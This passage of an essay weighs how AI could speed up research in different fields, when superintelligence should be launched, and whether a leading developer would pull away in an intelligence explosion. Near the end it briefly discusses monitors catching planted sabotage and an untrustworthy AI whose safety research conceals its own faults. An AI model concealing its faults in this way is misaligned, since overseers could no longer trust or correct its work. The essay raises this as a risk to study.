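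Finding proofs seems to have become dramatically faster, but other work may limit how much mathematics as a whole can speed up. If mathematicians used to spend a fifth of their time checking, explaining and choosing questions, and this work is as slow as before, the whole field can go at most five times faster. Some of the new papers may even slow it down. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University told reporters that some were "AI slop" and that he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had sent them.

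Human understanding may be less of a bottleneck than this suggests, because a later model could build on a correct proof that no person has understood. Models would then keep proving new theorems, though mathematicians who want to know why the theorems are true would still have to wait.

### Software: far more code, slightly more software

Software also needs no laboratory, and developers have used AI long enough to leave a large record. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier, to avoid comparing adopters with people who might be using AI tools privately.

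One study examined three generations of tools: programs that complete a line of code, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that carry out a task alone. Developers who had adopted all three produced about 17 times as many lines of code. They made 180% more commits, which are saved sets of related changes, and worked on 50% more projects. But they released only 30% more software.

By Amdahl's law, if writing code had become 17 times faster and everything else had stayed the same, a 30% gain in releases would mean that writing code had been only about a quarter of the work. People still had to review changes, combine them and decide what to release. This estimate is rough, since AI tools may use more lines of code to do the same thing.

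Demirer and colleagues also estimated how easily AI output can replace human effort at each stage. Their elasticity of substitution of 0.25 corresponds roughly to θ = −3 in Jones's model, a much stronger bottleneck than his median estimate of −1. This is surprising, because Jones named software as a field where progress might accelerate enormously. The comparison is loose because the models are structured differently, but it is a reason not to assume that a field will speed up just because its work is done on a computer.

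Users seem to have gained even less. The number of new apps rose in most of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. The additional apps may be of poor quality, or people may need longer to find them.

The study wasn't a randomised experiment, and developers may adopt a tool just as they start a busy period. The researchers tried to correct for this by matching adopters with equally active developers and checking that tools without AI did not show the same effect. They could not measure quality directly, and left out software that companies write for their own use, which could have improved more. The tools will get better at reviewing and releasing code, but for now the figure that matters most for research is closer to 1.3 than to 17.

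### AI research: good engineering, poor judgement

AI research matters more than its size suggests, because an AI that can speed it up could help build its own successor. Much of the work is programming, but researchers must also choose questions and decide what would answer them.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested these abilities on questions whose answers agents could not look up. They used the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a model for tables no longer resemble the data it started with. An agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 for using the model, plus computing power for experiments. Researchers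 who had written the papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

They rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired faulty computing environments. They also began with ideas similar to the original authors', but they abandoned their most ambitious ideas after small or badly designed tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. When automated reviewers criticised the work, the agents mostly added caveats to their claims instead of designing better experiments.

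Both agents had spent less than half of their budget for using the model, so a lack of resources didn't cause their mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its own software, and saw nearly all of the same failures.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers might also have preferred their own approach. Conference reviewing is also fairly random. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, it found that a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Still, these two papers were not close to acceptance, and both ran over the page limit, which would have been enough for NeurIPS to reject them without review.

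The result applies to open-ended research. Agents have already beaten human experts at improving a number that a computer can calculate, such as how quickly a small model trains. Kirgis and colleagues don't know how much of the work at frontier developers is of this kind. If most of it is, AI research could speed up a great deal before agents learn to judge which questions are worth asking. Newer models have also overtaken the ones tested, and the researchers plan to repeat the tests with several of the newer ones.

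### Biology: knowing what to do is not enough

There is less evidence from laboratories, and the best experiment tested people with little laboratory experience rather than researchers. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) examined whether AI helps such people carry out difficult procedures. The study randomly assigned 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading language models of the time. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks such as growing cells, copying DNA and producing a type of virus used in gene therapy.

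Only 5.2% of the group with AI and 6.6% of the group without it completed the three core tasks. With so few successes, the trial could have missed a real benefit. The AI group did better at growing cells (69% succeeded, compared with 55%) and finished that task about six days sooner. A later analysis of all the tasks together estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, meaning AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

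The models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences or recommended the wrong materials. Participants in both groups said YouTube had helped them most, perhaps because videos can show manual techniques.

The 1.4 does not measure the speed-up for biology as a whole. Experienced biologists already know how to grow cells and might use AI to choose better experiments, which this trial did not measure. The models are also more than a year old, and later ones may make fewer mistakes. The trial does show that a model can score well on written biology tests and still help little at the laboratory bench, where even perfect advice would not shorten the time cells take to grow.

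### Which fields would speed up first?

The evidence suggests that AI would speed up mathematics and theoretical computer science the most, at least for finding proofs. Software and the engineering side of AI research come next, because AI already does much of the work there but people still slow down the final result. Fields with good data and reliable simulations, such as parts of computational biology, could follow. Experimental biology, drug development and particle physics would probably come last, although that ranking is based more on the nature of their work than on measurements.

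The speed-up may vary as much within a field as between fields. AI helps most with tasks where it can test an answer quickly, such as a proof, a program or a faster way to train a model. Nearly every science has some tasks like this, so it is fair to call a research accelerator universal in its reach. But that doesn't mean every science will advance at a similar pace, or that people can use answers sooner because AI finds them faster.

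This changes the earlier test for funders, which assumed that AI would make every field three times faster. For a funder who cares about only one field, spending on AI does more good than an extra year's worth of direct research only if it brings the accelerator forward by more than 1/(*k* − 1) years. That threshold is about 40 days for a field that AI would make ten times faster, and more than two years for one that it would make 1.44 times faster.

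The unevenness also matters to a funder who cares equally about twenty fields. Suppose AI would make ten of them ten times faster and the other ten 1.44 times faster. Spending on AI then beats direct work in one of the first ten if it brings the AI forward by three days, but it must bring the AI forward by three weeks to beat direct work in one of the other ten. So the prospect of such AI is a better reason to postpone work it would speed up a lot, such as proving theorems, than work it would speed up less, such as clinical trials.

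## Would faster research make the world safer or more dangerous?

A research accelerator could help someone design a pathogen as well as a vaccine, and an AI able to do most scientific work might itself be dangerous. The calculations so far have not included these risks. Whether faster research would make people safer depends on which dangers it would remove and which it would bring closer.

### Bostrom's case for superintelligence first

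In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom argued that superintelligence should come early even though it might destroy humanity. His first premise was that people will have to face its dangers eventually, because bans would be too weak to stop its development.

Bostrom's second premise was that superintelligence would reduce other dangers. It could advise people on policy, and it would speed up work on nanotechnology, which builds things with atomic precision. Bostrom feared tiny self-copying machines that could destroy the biosphere, and he thought they might be much easier to build than a defence against them. He argued that faster research would shorten the dangerous period between the arrival of these machines and the arrival of a defence.

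Third, he thought that nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. (He allowed one exception, which was that nanotechnology would make it much easier to copy human minds into computers, and some people might think this a better route to superintelligence.) He therefore concluded that superintelligence should come first.

To illustrate the argument with invented numbers, suppose superintelligence has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. Nanotechnology also has a 20% chance if it comes first, but only 5% if a superintelligence is already there to help manage it. Humanity then has a 76% chance of surviving both if superintelligence comes first (0.8 × 0.95), and a 64% chance if nanotechnology does (0.8 × 0.8). Both products include the chance of surviving superintelligence, so raising the risk from superintelligence to 50% or 90% would not change which order is better.

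That holds only if waiting would not make superintelligence any safer. If the extra years reduced its risk from 20% to 5%, the two orders would be equally good, and any further reduction would favour waiting. Bostrom's first premise is that people can't avoid the risk from AI forever. Even so, the risk might be smaller if they faced it later.

The premise is also open to doubt. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) argues that Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly. An imperfect ban can still be worth having, just as a lock is, even though it won't stop a determined burglar. He suggests that public opposition stopped or delayed some kinds of nuclear technology just by making them expensive. Bostrom's claim was about technologies that need neither rare materials nor large factories, but today's most capable AI needs advanced chips. One company, ASML, has a near monopoly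 on the machines that print them, and Nielsen thinks others might need well over a decade to catch up. So it is easier to believe that superintelligence will come eventually than that nobody could delay it by ten years, and such a delay might be enough to change the order in which technologies arrive.

### What if attackers gain more than defenders?

Nielsen's main objection is to the second premise. If superintelligence helps attackers more than defenders, he points out, it simply makes the situation worse.

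Suppose a weapon needs 10 years of research at today's pace. The defence against it needs 12 years of research, followed by 2 years of manufacturing and distribution that AI does not speed up.

| | Weapon ready | Defence in place | Time without defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No accelerator | Year 10 | Year 14 | 4 years |
| All research 10 times faster | Year 1 | Year 3.2 | 2.2 years |
| Weapon research 10 times faster, defensive research twice as fast | Year 1 | Year 8 | 7 years |

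If weapon research goes ten times faster, defensive research has to go more than four times faster to shorten the dangerous period. That may be hard where defence depends on slow steps. Vaccines, for example, need clinical trials, which attackers don't run. But attackers also have to do laboratory work, and the 2025 trial with beginners found little sign that AI helped them complete it. Defenders also usually have more money and may get the best models first.

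Speeding up only protective research would require knowing which research is protective, and Nielsen doubts that people can reliably tell. The missile shield that Ronald Reagan proposed for the United States looks defensive, but a country that no longer fears retaliation may be more willing to strike first. A nuclear force that can survive an attack and strike back could devastate another country, although its purpose is to deter attacks. Devices that connect brains to computers might help people keep up with AI, or they might give governments and companies influence over people's minds. Some people see geoengineering as a remedy for climate change, but Bostrom has warned against forms of it that would let individuals alter the climate on their own. Even a vaccine can help an attacker who withholds it from the other side, though Nielsen thinks vaccines are clearly protective overall.

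He finds it easier to judge technologies that already exist, such as flame-retardant building materials, than the long-run effects of new ones. He therefore wants independent people to reassess those effects regularly.

Nielsen also wonders whether people's judgements simply follow the worries of the day. In 2002 many people were publicly worried about nanotechnology, and AI looked like a remedy. By 2024 it was the other way round. Yet he has gradually come to think it at least plausible that people will need superintelligence to develop protective technologies, which unsettles him.

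### State risk and step risk

A state risk grows for as long as a condition lasts. For example, the longer people live without a way to deflect asteroids, the more likely one is to hit them. A step risk comes from a transition, such as switching on the first superintelligence, and it doesn't grow just because the transition happens later.

Moving faster reduces a state risk if it ends the dangerous condition sooner. It tends to increase a step risk, because people have less time to prepare. Waiting helps only if they use the time to make the step safer.

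One can put the two together. Let *h* be the yearly state risk that superintelligence would end, and let *p*(*t*) be the step risk of launching it after *t* years. The chance of surviving both is

$$e^{-ht}\,(1-p(t)).$$

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) describes Binder's model of this trade-off. In the model, the best time to launch is when the chance of a safe launch is growing, in percentage terms, at the rate *h*. If the step risk shrinks at a steady rate *r*, this happens when the risk has fallen to *h*/(*h* + *r*).

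Suppose the step risk is 20% today and safety research reduces it by a tenth each year. If the state risk is 0.1% a year, it is best to wait 29 years, until the step risk is just under 1%. If the state risk is 1% a year, the best wait is only eight years.

The case for haste therefore depends on state risk being high. Natural disasters don't seem to add much, since humanity has survived them for hundreds of thousands of years. (*Existential Risks* warns against relying too heavily on this record, because any species able to look back on its past must have survived, even if most species like ours died out.) Nuclear war and engineered pandemics probably add more, but nobody knows how much. In a 2014 book, also titled *Superintelligence*, Bostrom judged the state risks of the world before AI to be low compared with the step risk from AI. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a guide for a group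 reading the book, this was a big reason he thought fast progress in computer hardware undesirable. That view is hard to reconcile with his earlier wish for superintelligence to come soon.

Research can also create new state risks. Once thousands of people know how to make a dangerous pathogen, there is some chance every year that one of them will. Faster research could create that risk sooner, and the risk would last until someone put a good defence in place.

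### Ord's argument about the end of humanity

Even if research helped attackers and defenders equally, faster progress could be bad, as Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024). He imagines that all kinds of progress, including moral and political progress, jump ahead by a year. If life generally gets better over time, people in each later year will be better off than they would have been. But humanity will end one day, and the value of the jump depends on whether it also makes that end come sooner.

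For example, suppose humanity has five periods left and the quality of life in them is 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which adds up to 15. Then suppose progress jumps ahead by one period. If humanity ends on a fixed date, perhaps because the sun burns out, people get 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, which adds up to 20. If humanity ends because of something people invent, the invention also comes one period sooner, so people get 2, 3, 4 and 5, which adds up to 14.

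More generally, let *q*(*t*) be the quality of life at time *t* and let *T* be the date when humanity would have ended. Jumping ahead by a year changes the total by

$$\int_T^{T+1} q(t)\,dt-\int_0^1 q(t)\,dt$$

if the end date is fixed, and by only the second term if the end comes a year sooner. The second term is always a loss when life is worth living. People skip a year at today's quality and get nothing in exchange.

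The formula gives a rough threshold for how likely a progress-driven end must be before jumping ahead is no longer worthwhile on average. If life at a fixed end date would be ten times as good as it is now, the threshold is 90%. If it would be only twice as good, the threshold is 50%. These thresholds favour progress, because they are calculated as if going faster changes only the date of a catastrophe and not how likely it is. Ord does not say that progress is bad or estimate which kind of ending is more likely.

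A research accelerator would also advance some areas more than others, probably technology more than laws or moral understanding. Ord notes that if advancing everything together were bad but advancing some parts were good, advancing only the other parts would probably be even worse. He thinks this could be a reason to boost moral and institutional progress, and perhaps even to delay science and technology. His argument therefore gives more reason to worry about research-accelerating AI than about progress in general.

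Bostrom summarises a possible answer from the economist Leopold Aschenbrenner. The world may be in a "time of perils", in which it can build doomsday weapons but isn't yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth could get people through this period sooner and improve their long-run chances, even if it made the next few years more dangerous. This answer works only if people spend much more on safety as they get richer, and do so before the new weapons arrive.

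### Bostrom's answer for people alive today

In a 2026 paper, Bostrom considers when superintelligence would be best for people alive now, leaving out future generations. He compares launching it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient.

He estimates that people have an average of about 40 years left, because global life expectancy is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30. He supposes that superintelligence could give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which is about 0.07% a year. People would then live for another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the probability that superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy if

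$$(1-x)\times 1400>40,\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad x<1-\frac{40}{1400}\approx 97\%.$$

If superintelligence added only 20 years, leaving people 60 instead of 40, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. Most of the tolerance for risk therefore comes from an assumption about how far medicine can slow ageing. An AI that cured several major diseases but did not slow ageing would be closer to the 33% case.

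Bostrom then allows people to wait while safety research continues. The calculation is much like the one for state and step risk, except that ordinary deaths take the place of a catastrophe. Let *m*₀ be today's death rate (1/40 a year), *m*₁ the death rate after a successful launch (1/1400), and *r* the rate at which the risk shrinks. It is best to launch when the risk has fallen to

$$\frac{m_0-m_1}{m_0+r}.$$

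His formula gives these waiting times.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 5% | At 20% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |

Waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths in the meantime if safety research is very slow, and only a short wait is needed if it is very fast.

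The eight months in the middle of the table and the 29 years from the earlier calculation both assume a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year. They differ in the harm they assign to a year's delay. In Bostrom's model, a year's delay means the deaths of about 2.5% of the people now alive. In the other model, it carries a 0.1% chance of losing everyone, including all future generations. Much of the disagreement about haste may come from this moral choice, and people who agree on every technical question could still differ by decades on how long to wait.

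Bostrom's 2026 paper also considers what happens if each extra year of life matters less than the one before, since few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying now. This makes the waits somewhat longer. He also expects safety research to speed up greatly once AGI exists, because researchers can then study the real system and use it to help them. They might make very rapid progress for weeks or months and fast progress for about a year, before the easy problems run out.

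In many of his scenarios, it is best to reach AGI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it fully, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Ideally, people would decide how long to pause by testing the system, and wait longer if it kept failing. He also warns that a badly designed pause could do harm. It might drive the work into military programmes or less careful countries, or it might never end. Chips and algorithms might also keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced suddenly when it ended.

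One of Bostrom's results is a reason to prefer a weaker research accelerator. If people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, even without AGI, most of them could reasonably wait a long time for superintelligence, and he suggests that 50 years might make sense. An AI that was good at medical research but posed little danger could bring about such a slowdown in ageing, though he thinks clinical trials would prevent a quick fall in death rates.

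### Objections to the surgery comparison

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to counting only people alive now. He finds this especially strange coming from Bostrom, whose earlier work did so much to persuade people that future generations matter. He worries that policymakers will act on the conclusions of Bostrom's paper while Bostrom can say that he never recommended them.

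Bostrom has told critics that he doesn't endorse this moral view all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more complicated view, and that working out the consequences of each part separately is useful. He did the same in earlier papers for the view that counts everyone who might ever live. He adds that voters and governments give little weight to people in the far future, and not much to living people in other countries. That may be true, but it doesn't show how governments should behave. The paper says that it doesn't support any particular policy on its own.

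Häggström also objects that the paper is about how long and how well people live, when they care about much else. He thinks most people would be appalled by an offer of a 1,000-year life in exchange for even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse. Bostrom does discuss concern for others. A grandmother might want to delay AGI for her grandchildren's sake, but they might want it sooner for hers, and he expects these wishes to roughly cancel out. This argument covers living relatives, but not the common wish for humanity to continue.

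Häggström's last objection is about consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence, though he doesn't require unanimity, which would amount to a ban. Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent. It matters even if all of his calculations are right, just as a surgeon with excellent odds still has to ask the patient. The people affected also have conflicting interests. By Bostrom's own account, the best launch date is earlier for old and sick people than for young and healthy people.

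Judging a launch by average life expectancy causes another problem. Bostrom writes that one can read the risk as the share of humanity expected to die. Suppose a launch was certain to kill 96% of people and give everyone else 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 56, so the launch would be worthwhile under the simple model, but hardly anyone would call it a success. Giving extra years less value makes the result less extreme.

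### Choosing which research gets faster

People who take these dangers seriously can try to choose which research gets faster and prepare for the rest, without opposing faster research in general. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* takes roughly this position. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect rapid research to force decisions about new weapons, AI-backed dictatorship, the rights of digital minds and the ownership of resources in space. They disagree with people who think that a safe superintelligence would solve all our other problems, and that everything therefore depends on making it safe.

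They argue that people can't leave all of this to a later AI, because some of the problems will arrive before there is a superintelligence people can trust, and some solutions only work in advance. For example, countries might agree to share power while none of them knows which will have the most powerful AI, but a country that already had it would have much less reason to agree. Slow institutions also need to start changing years before anyone relies on them.

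Even with good advice from an AI, people could be short of time to make decisions. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of the past century squeezed into ten years. The Manhattan Project begins three months before the bombing of Hiroshima. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer a Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, they would have chosen a different and much riskier course. An AI adviser could set out the options in seconds, but politicians would still need time to understand them and negotiate. This need for time weakens Bostrom's hope in 2002 that a superintelligence would make people safer by advising them on policy.

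MacAskill and Moorhouse don't claim that rapid progress would be worse than ordinary progress. They want AI tools for making decisions and striking deals to be developed early, and they want to remove rules that would needlessly stop governments from using them.

IFP applies the same idea to particular technologies. In cybersecurity, speeding up defence may be enough, because an AI that finds weaknesses in software can also help to fix them, and defenders can send out the fix quickly. Some parts of biosecurity seem to favour attackers, because it takes a long time to install germ-killing lamps or vaccinate a population. IFP wants to speed up these defences too, but it also wants limits on access, such as requiring DNA synthesis companies to check their orders and customers. As in the earlier example of the weapon and its defence, faster research does less to close the gap when the defence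 takes longer to distribute.

Developers may also notice a dangerous ability in their own unreleased models before it becomes widely available. IFP wants governments to use that time, for instance to stockpile protective equipment and look for new pathogens in waste water. In other cases it recommends waiting for better AI. Proving that all the software in power grids and hospitals is secure would be extremely expensive today but might suddenly become affordable as AI improves. Governments could prepare now by fixing their slow purchasing rules.

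IFP also thinks the original idea of differential technological development puts too little weight on the harm caused by delay. It cites a list of achievable medical technologies, including vaccines for malaria and for tuberculosis in adults, that would together save about 3.6 million lives a year but probably won't be available within five years without extra effort.

Nielsen's doubts about sorting technologies apply to all of this, but less than they do to AI as a whole, because it is easier to judge whether a tuberculosis vaccine is protective than whether a general-purpose model is. But a developer can't easily train a general-purpose model to have only protective abilities. Funders and governments probably have more influence after the model is trained, when they decide which projects to pay for, which data to release and who may use the riskiest tools.

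### What if AI does the safety research?

AI could also speed up research on AI safety. Suppose that superintelligence has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and that human researchers reduce this risk by a tenth each year. A six-month pause would lower the risk only to 19%. If AI researchers could reduce it by nine-tenths each year, the same pause would lower it to about 6%. Human researchers working alone would need 11 years to achieve that.

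This is a reason to hurry towards AI that can do safety research, since 11 years of human work might then take only six months. It is also a reason to pause once that AI exists, because each month of delay would allow so much safety research. Bostrom accepts both reasons and advises moving fast and then pausing.

It isn't clear that AI could speed up safety research this much. A computer can score some of the work, for example by measuring how often a monitoring program catches planted sabotage, and AI agents are already good at improving scores. How a system will behave in untested situations is much harder to measure. The agents whose conference papers were rejected tended to answer criticism with caveats, which would be a serious fault in safety research.

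Good's hope that the machine would tell people how to control it also left a problem unsolved, because an untrustworthy AI might produce research that concealed its own faults. People would have to check the work, and checking could become the slow step, as it has in mathematics.

The same AI could help to build more capable and dangerous systems. If the danger grew as fast as safety research reduced it, faster research would not make the world safer. A developer could avoid this by using its AI only for safety research for a while, but its competitors might overtake it. Bostrom thinks that today's leading developer is only a few months ahead. A developer that paused alone could perhaps use the first weeks or months of very rapid safety progress, but not the year of fast progress that he expects to follow.

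## Would the first to automate research pull away?

A developer that pauses alone loses its lead once its rivals catch up. The value of a few months' lead depends on how much AI progress speeds up further AI research. If this effect is strong, a few months could make the leader many times more capable than anyone else, but if it is weak, the difference between two developers matters less and less as both improve.

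### When does a lead grow?

Suppose a developer's AI has capability *A*, which grows at the rate

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=A^{p}.$$

If capability rises by 1%, progress speeds up by about *p*%. The exponent *p* plays the same role as the total in Cunningham and colleagues' condition for acceleration, although their *A* stood only for algorithmic efficiency.

Now suppose two developers follow this path six months apart, and neither learns anything from the other. The follower reaches each level of capability six months after the leader did, so the lead in time never changes. The ratio between their capabilities usually does. Dividing both sides by *A* gives growth in percentage terms:

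$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt}=A^{p-1}.$$

The more capable developer pulls away if *p* is more than 1, because its capability then grows faster in percentage terms than the other developer's. If *p* is less than 1, it grows more slowly and the ratio between their capabilities shrinks.

| *p* | Capability over time | Leader's capability divided by follower's |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | *t*²/4 | 2.25 when the follower has been going for 12 months, 1.21 at 60 months |
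| 1 | Exponential | Constant (2, if capability doubles every six months) |
| 2 | 1/(*T* − *t*) | 1.5 when the leader is 12 months from *T*, 7 when it is one month away |

With *p* = 2, capability would become infinite at time *T*, which is impossible in a real system. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) explains why such formulas must stop applying. It describes computer scientist Ray Solomonoff's 1985 toy model, in which AIs doing research take two years to double the speed of computers. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months, and speed becomes infinite after four years. But this requires the time needed to design and build each successor to keep shrinking towards zero. Training models and manufacturing chips probably take some minimum time, so only a finite number of cycles can happen before any given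 date. Progress may also stop earlier because of limits on chips, algorithms or training data.

According to Forethought's paper, progress could plausibly start out exponential at human speed, accelerate as AI takes over the work, become exponential again at machine speed, and finally level off. The advantage from a six-month lead would vary greatly between these phases. If capability doubles every six months at human speed, the leader is twice as capable as the follower. If it doubles every month at machine speed, and this phase lasts long enough for both to be in it, the leader is 64 times as capable. Once the leader reaches the ceiling, the follower catches up six months later.

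A large gap could open even if research did not keep accelerating. If AI made research follow its old path ten times faster, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old pace.

The ratio also depends on how one measures capability. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, the usual rating for players, but their odds of beating a fixed opponent have improved exponentially. If one program stayed a constant time ahead of another, the ratio of their odds would stay constant while the ratio of their Elo ratings shrank, even though both ratios describe the same games. So a ratio of 64 is alarming only if capability is measured by something useful, such as how much research the leader can do in a day.

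### Is the feedback strong enough?

Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, examines the hypothesis that AI able to do all AI research would set off a runaway loop. Later work by Davidson and others shows how this could happen without any new chips. Let *A* now be the efficiency of AI software. With a fixed number of chips, doubling *A* doubles the number of AI researchers a developer can run. If progress is proportional to the number of researchers to the power λ, and ideas get harder to find at a rate β, then

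$$\frac{dA}{dt}\propto A^{\lambda}\times A^{1-\beta}=A^{1+\lambda-\beta}.$$

The exponent *p* is more than 1 if λ is greater than β, that is, if extra researchers speed up progress more than the growing difficulty of research slows it. With invented values of λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, *p* is 1.2 and the leader pulls away. If β is 0.8 instead, *p* is 0.8 and the ratio shrinks.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the loop is now, while people still do much of the work. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. They multiply three numbers:

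- The return to research is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year.
- The response of capability to efficiency is about 6.5, on a scale based on the ECI.
- The amount by which one more ECI point raises research effort is unknown.

Progress accelerates on its own only if the product exceeds 1, which requires each ECI point to raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

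Cunningham and colleagues test whether that is happening by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. When the older model came out, studies had found no clear gain from using AI in engineering. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. That is a compound gain of about 9% per point, whereas 15% per point would have made them more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is probably too high, and conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

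However, 9% is an average, and they think the return is rising. If AI had added nothing over the first eight points and the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight, the recent return would be 19% per point, above the 15% threshold. The threshold is also uncertain, and they cite one estimate that algorithmic progress is tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would lower it to about 7%. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are growing much faster than before and progress is not, the threshold is higher than 15%.

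Two of the economists, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, call the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. They also can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Watching the pace of progress may not settle the question either. In the model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), a loop can start amplifying itself before any acceleration is visible, and progress can be rapid without such a loop.

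### How many researchers can work at once?

These models assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that this can't be right for very large numbers of researchers. No matter how many engineers join a robot factory, they won't double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. AI research has similar limits. Some computations in a training run must wait for earlier ones, and a million AI researchers are useful only if they avoid repeating each other's work and can combine their results.

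Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, calls the tools that ease these limits "parallelisation technology". One example is Anthropic's system for coordinating teams of AI agents. He distinguishes three cases once AI has automated research, each with a different consequence for a leader.

If parallelisation technology improves at least as fast as the supply of AI researchers, progress still explodes, as in the simpler models, and the leader pulls away. If it improves more slowly than that supply but faster than technology in general, progress still explodes, but more slowly, so followers have longer to respond. If it improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation speeds up progress but does not make it accelerate indefinitely. The ratio between the two developers would then rise for a while and settle at a new constant level.

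Nobody has measured which case applies. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed time, to see when extra agents stop helping. He expects one large jump at the start, because new copies of a model need no training to share code and results. But the copies also share biases, and he thinks a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Shared biases could help followers as a group, since several developers with different models may try ideas that all of the leader's copies overlook.

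### The sceptics' case

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, thinks the loop is much further from sustaining itself than Cunningham and colleagues' figures suggest. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he says it would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger to do so. He still expects AI to progress faster than nearly any other technology, and he warns that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it and that he could be underestimating it too.

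Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises his reasons. AI can automate only short pieces of research so far. Each gain in capability should speed up research less than the last, and further progress will need exponentially more chips and money. He also saw no sign that progress was accelerating.

A later METR report on Anthropic disputes the claim about acceleration. METR finds that Anthropic's progress sped up in late 2025, and guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. The report relies on Anthropic's own index of capability and on unpublished data, so outsiders can't check much of it. Even if it is right, the acceleration might not sustain itself. If Claude doubled the speed of research but then didn't increase it further, a six-month lead would represent twice as much progress as before, but that amount wouldn't keep growing.

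The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has another reply: he thinks AI research resembles mathematics because persistence can uncover many easy gains. In mathematics, AI went from failing to add four-digit numbers reliably in 2023 to producing OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution. The comparison is plausible for work that a computer can score, but less convincing for judging which ideas to pursue, which the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' test did badly.

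Several forecasters brought their dates for superintelligence forward after the METR report. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks they moved in the right direction but worries that some now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than just a possibility.

Magnus Vinding raises a more general objection in *When Machines Improve Machines*, arguing that people have always used their best tools to build better ones. He quotes Naam's 2010 example of Intel, which used its fast chips to design faster chips. That was a real feedback loop, but Intel's growth slowed as the company got larger. Vinding thinks that even a million times as many software developers would soon run short of hardware and energy, and would then have to return to the slow work of improving the whole economy.

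The Intel example is weaker than it looks because Intel's computers never replaced the hundreds of people who worked on each chip. A loop that improves only some of the inputs can easily be too weak to sustain itself, and automated research would improve more of them. The remark about hardware and energy is harder to answer. Vinding points out that most engines and power plants already reach 15% to 40% of their maximum possible efficiency, so their efficiency can't double more than a couple of times. Software has had much more room to improve. Cunningham and colleagues report that the computing needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. But they also discuss evidence that many such gains are larger in bigger training runs, so a leader with much better algorithms might have to wait for more chips before it could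 benefit fully.

### What shortens or lengthens a lead

Real developers can copy each other, but copying stops a leader from pulling away only if it is fast compared with the acceleration. Suppose copying lets the follower cover the leader's old ground 25% faster than the leader did. A six-month lead then shrinks by about a week every month and disappears after two years. If capability doubles every six months, the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's falls from 2 to less than 1.5 over 11 months. But if *p* = 2 and the leader starts 12 months from *T*, the ratio rises from 1.5 to 4.25 over the same period, compared with 7 without copying.

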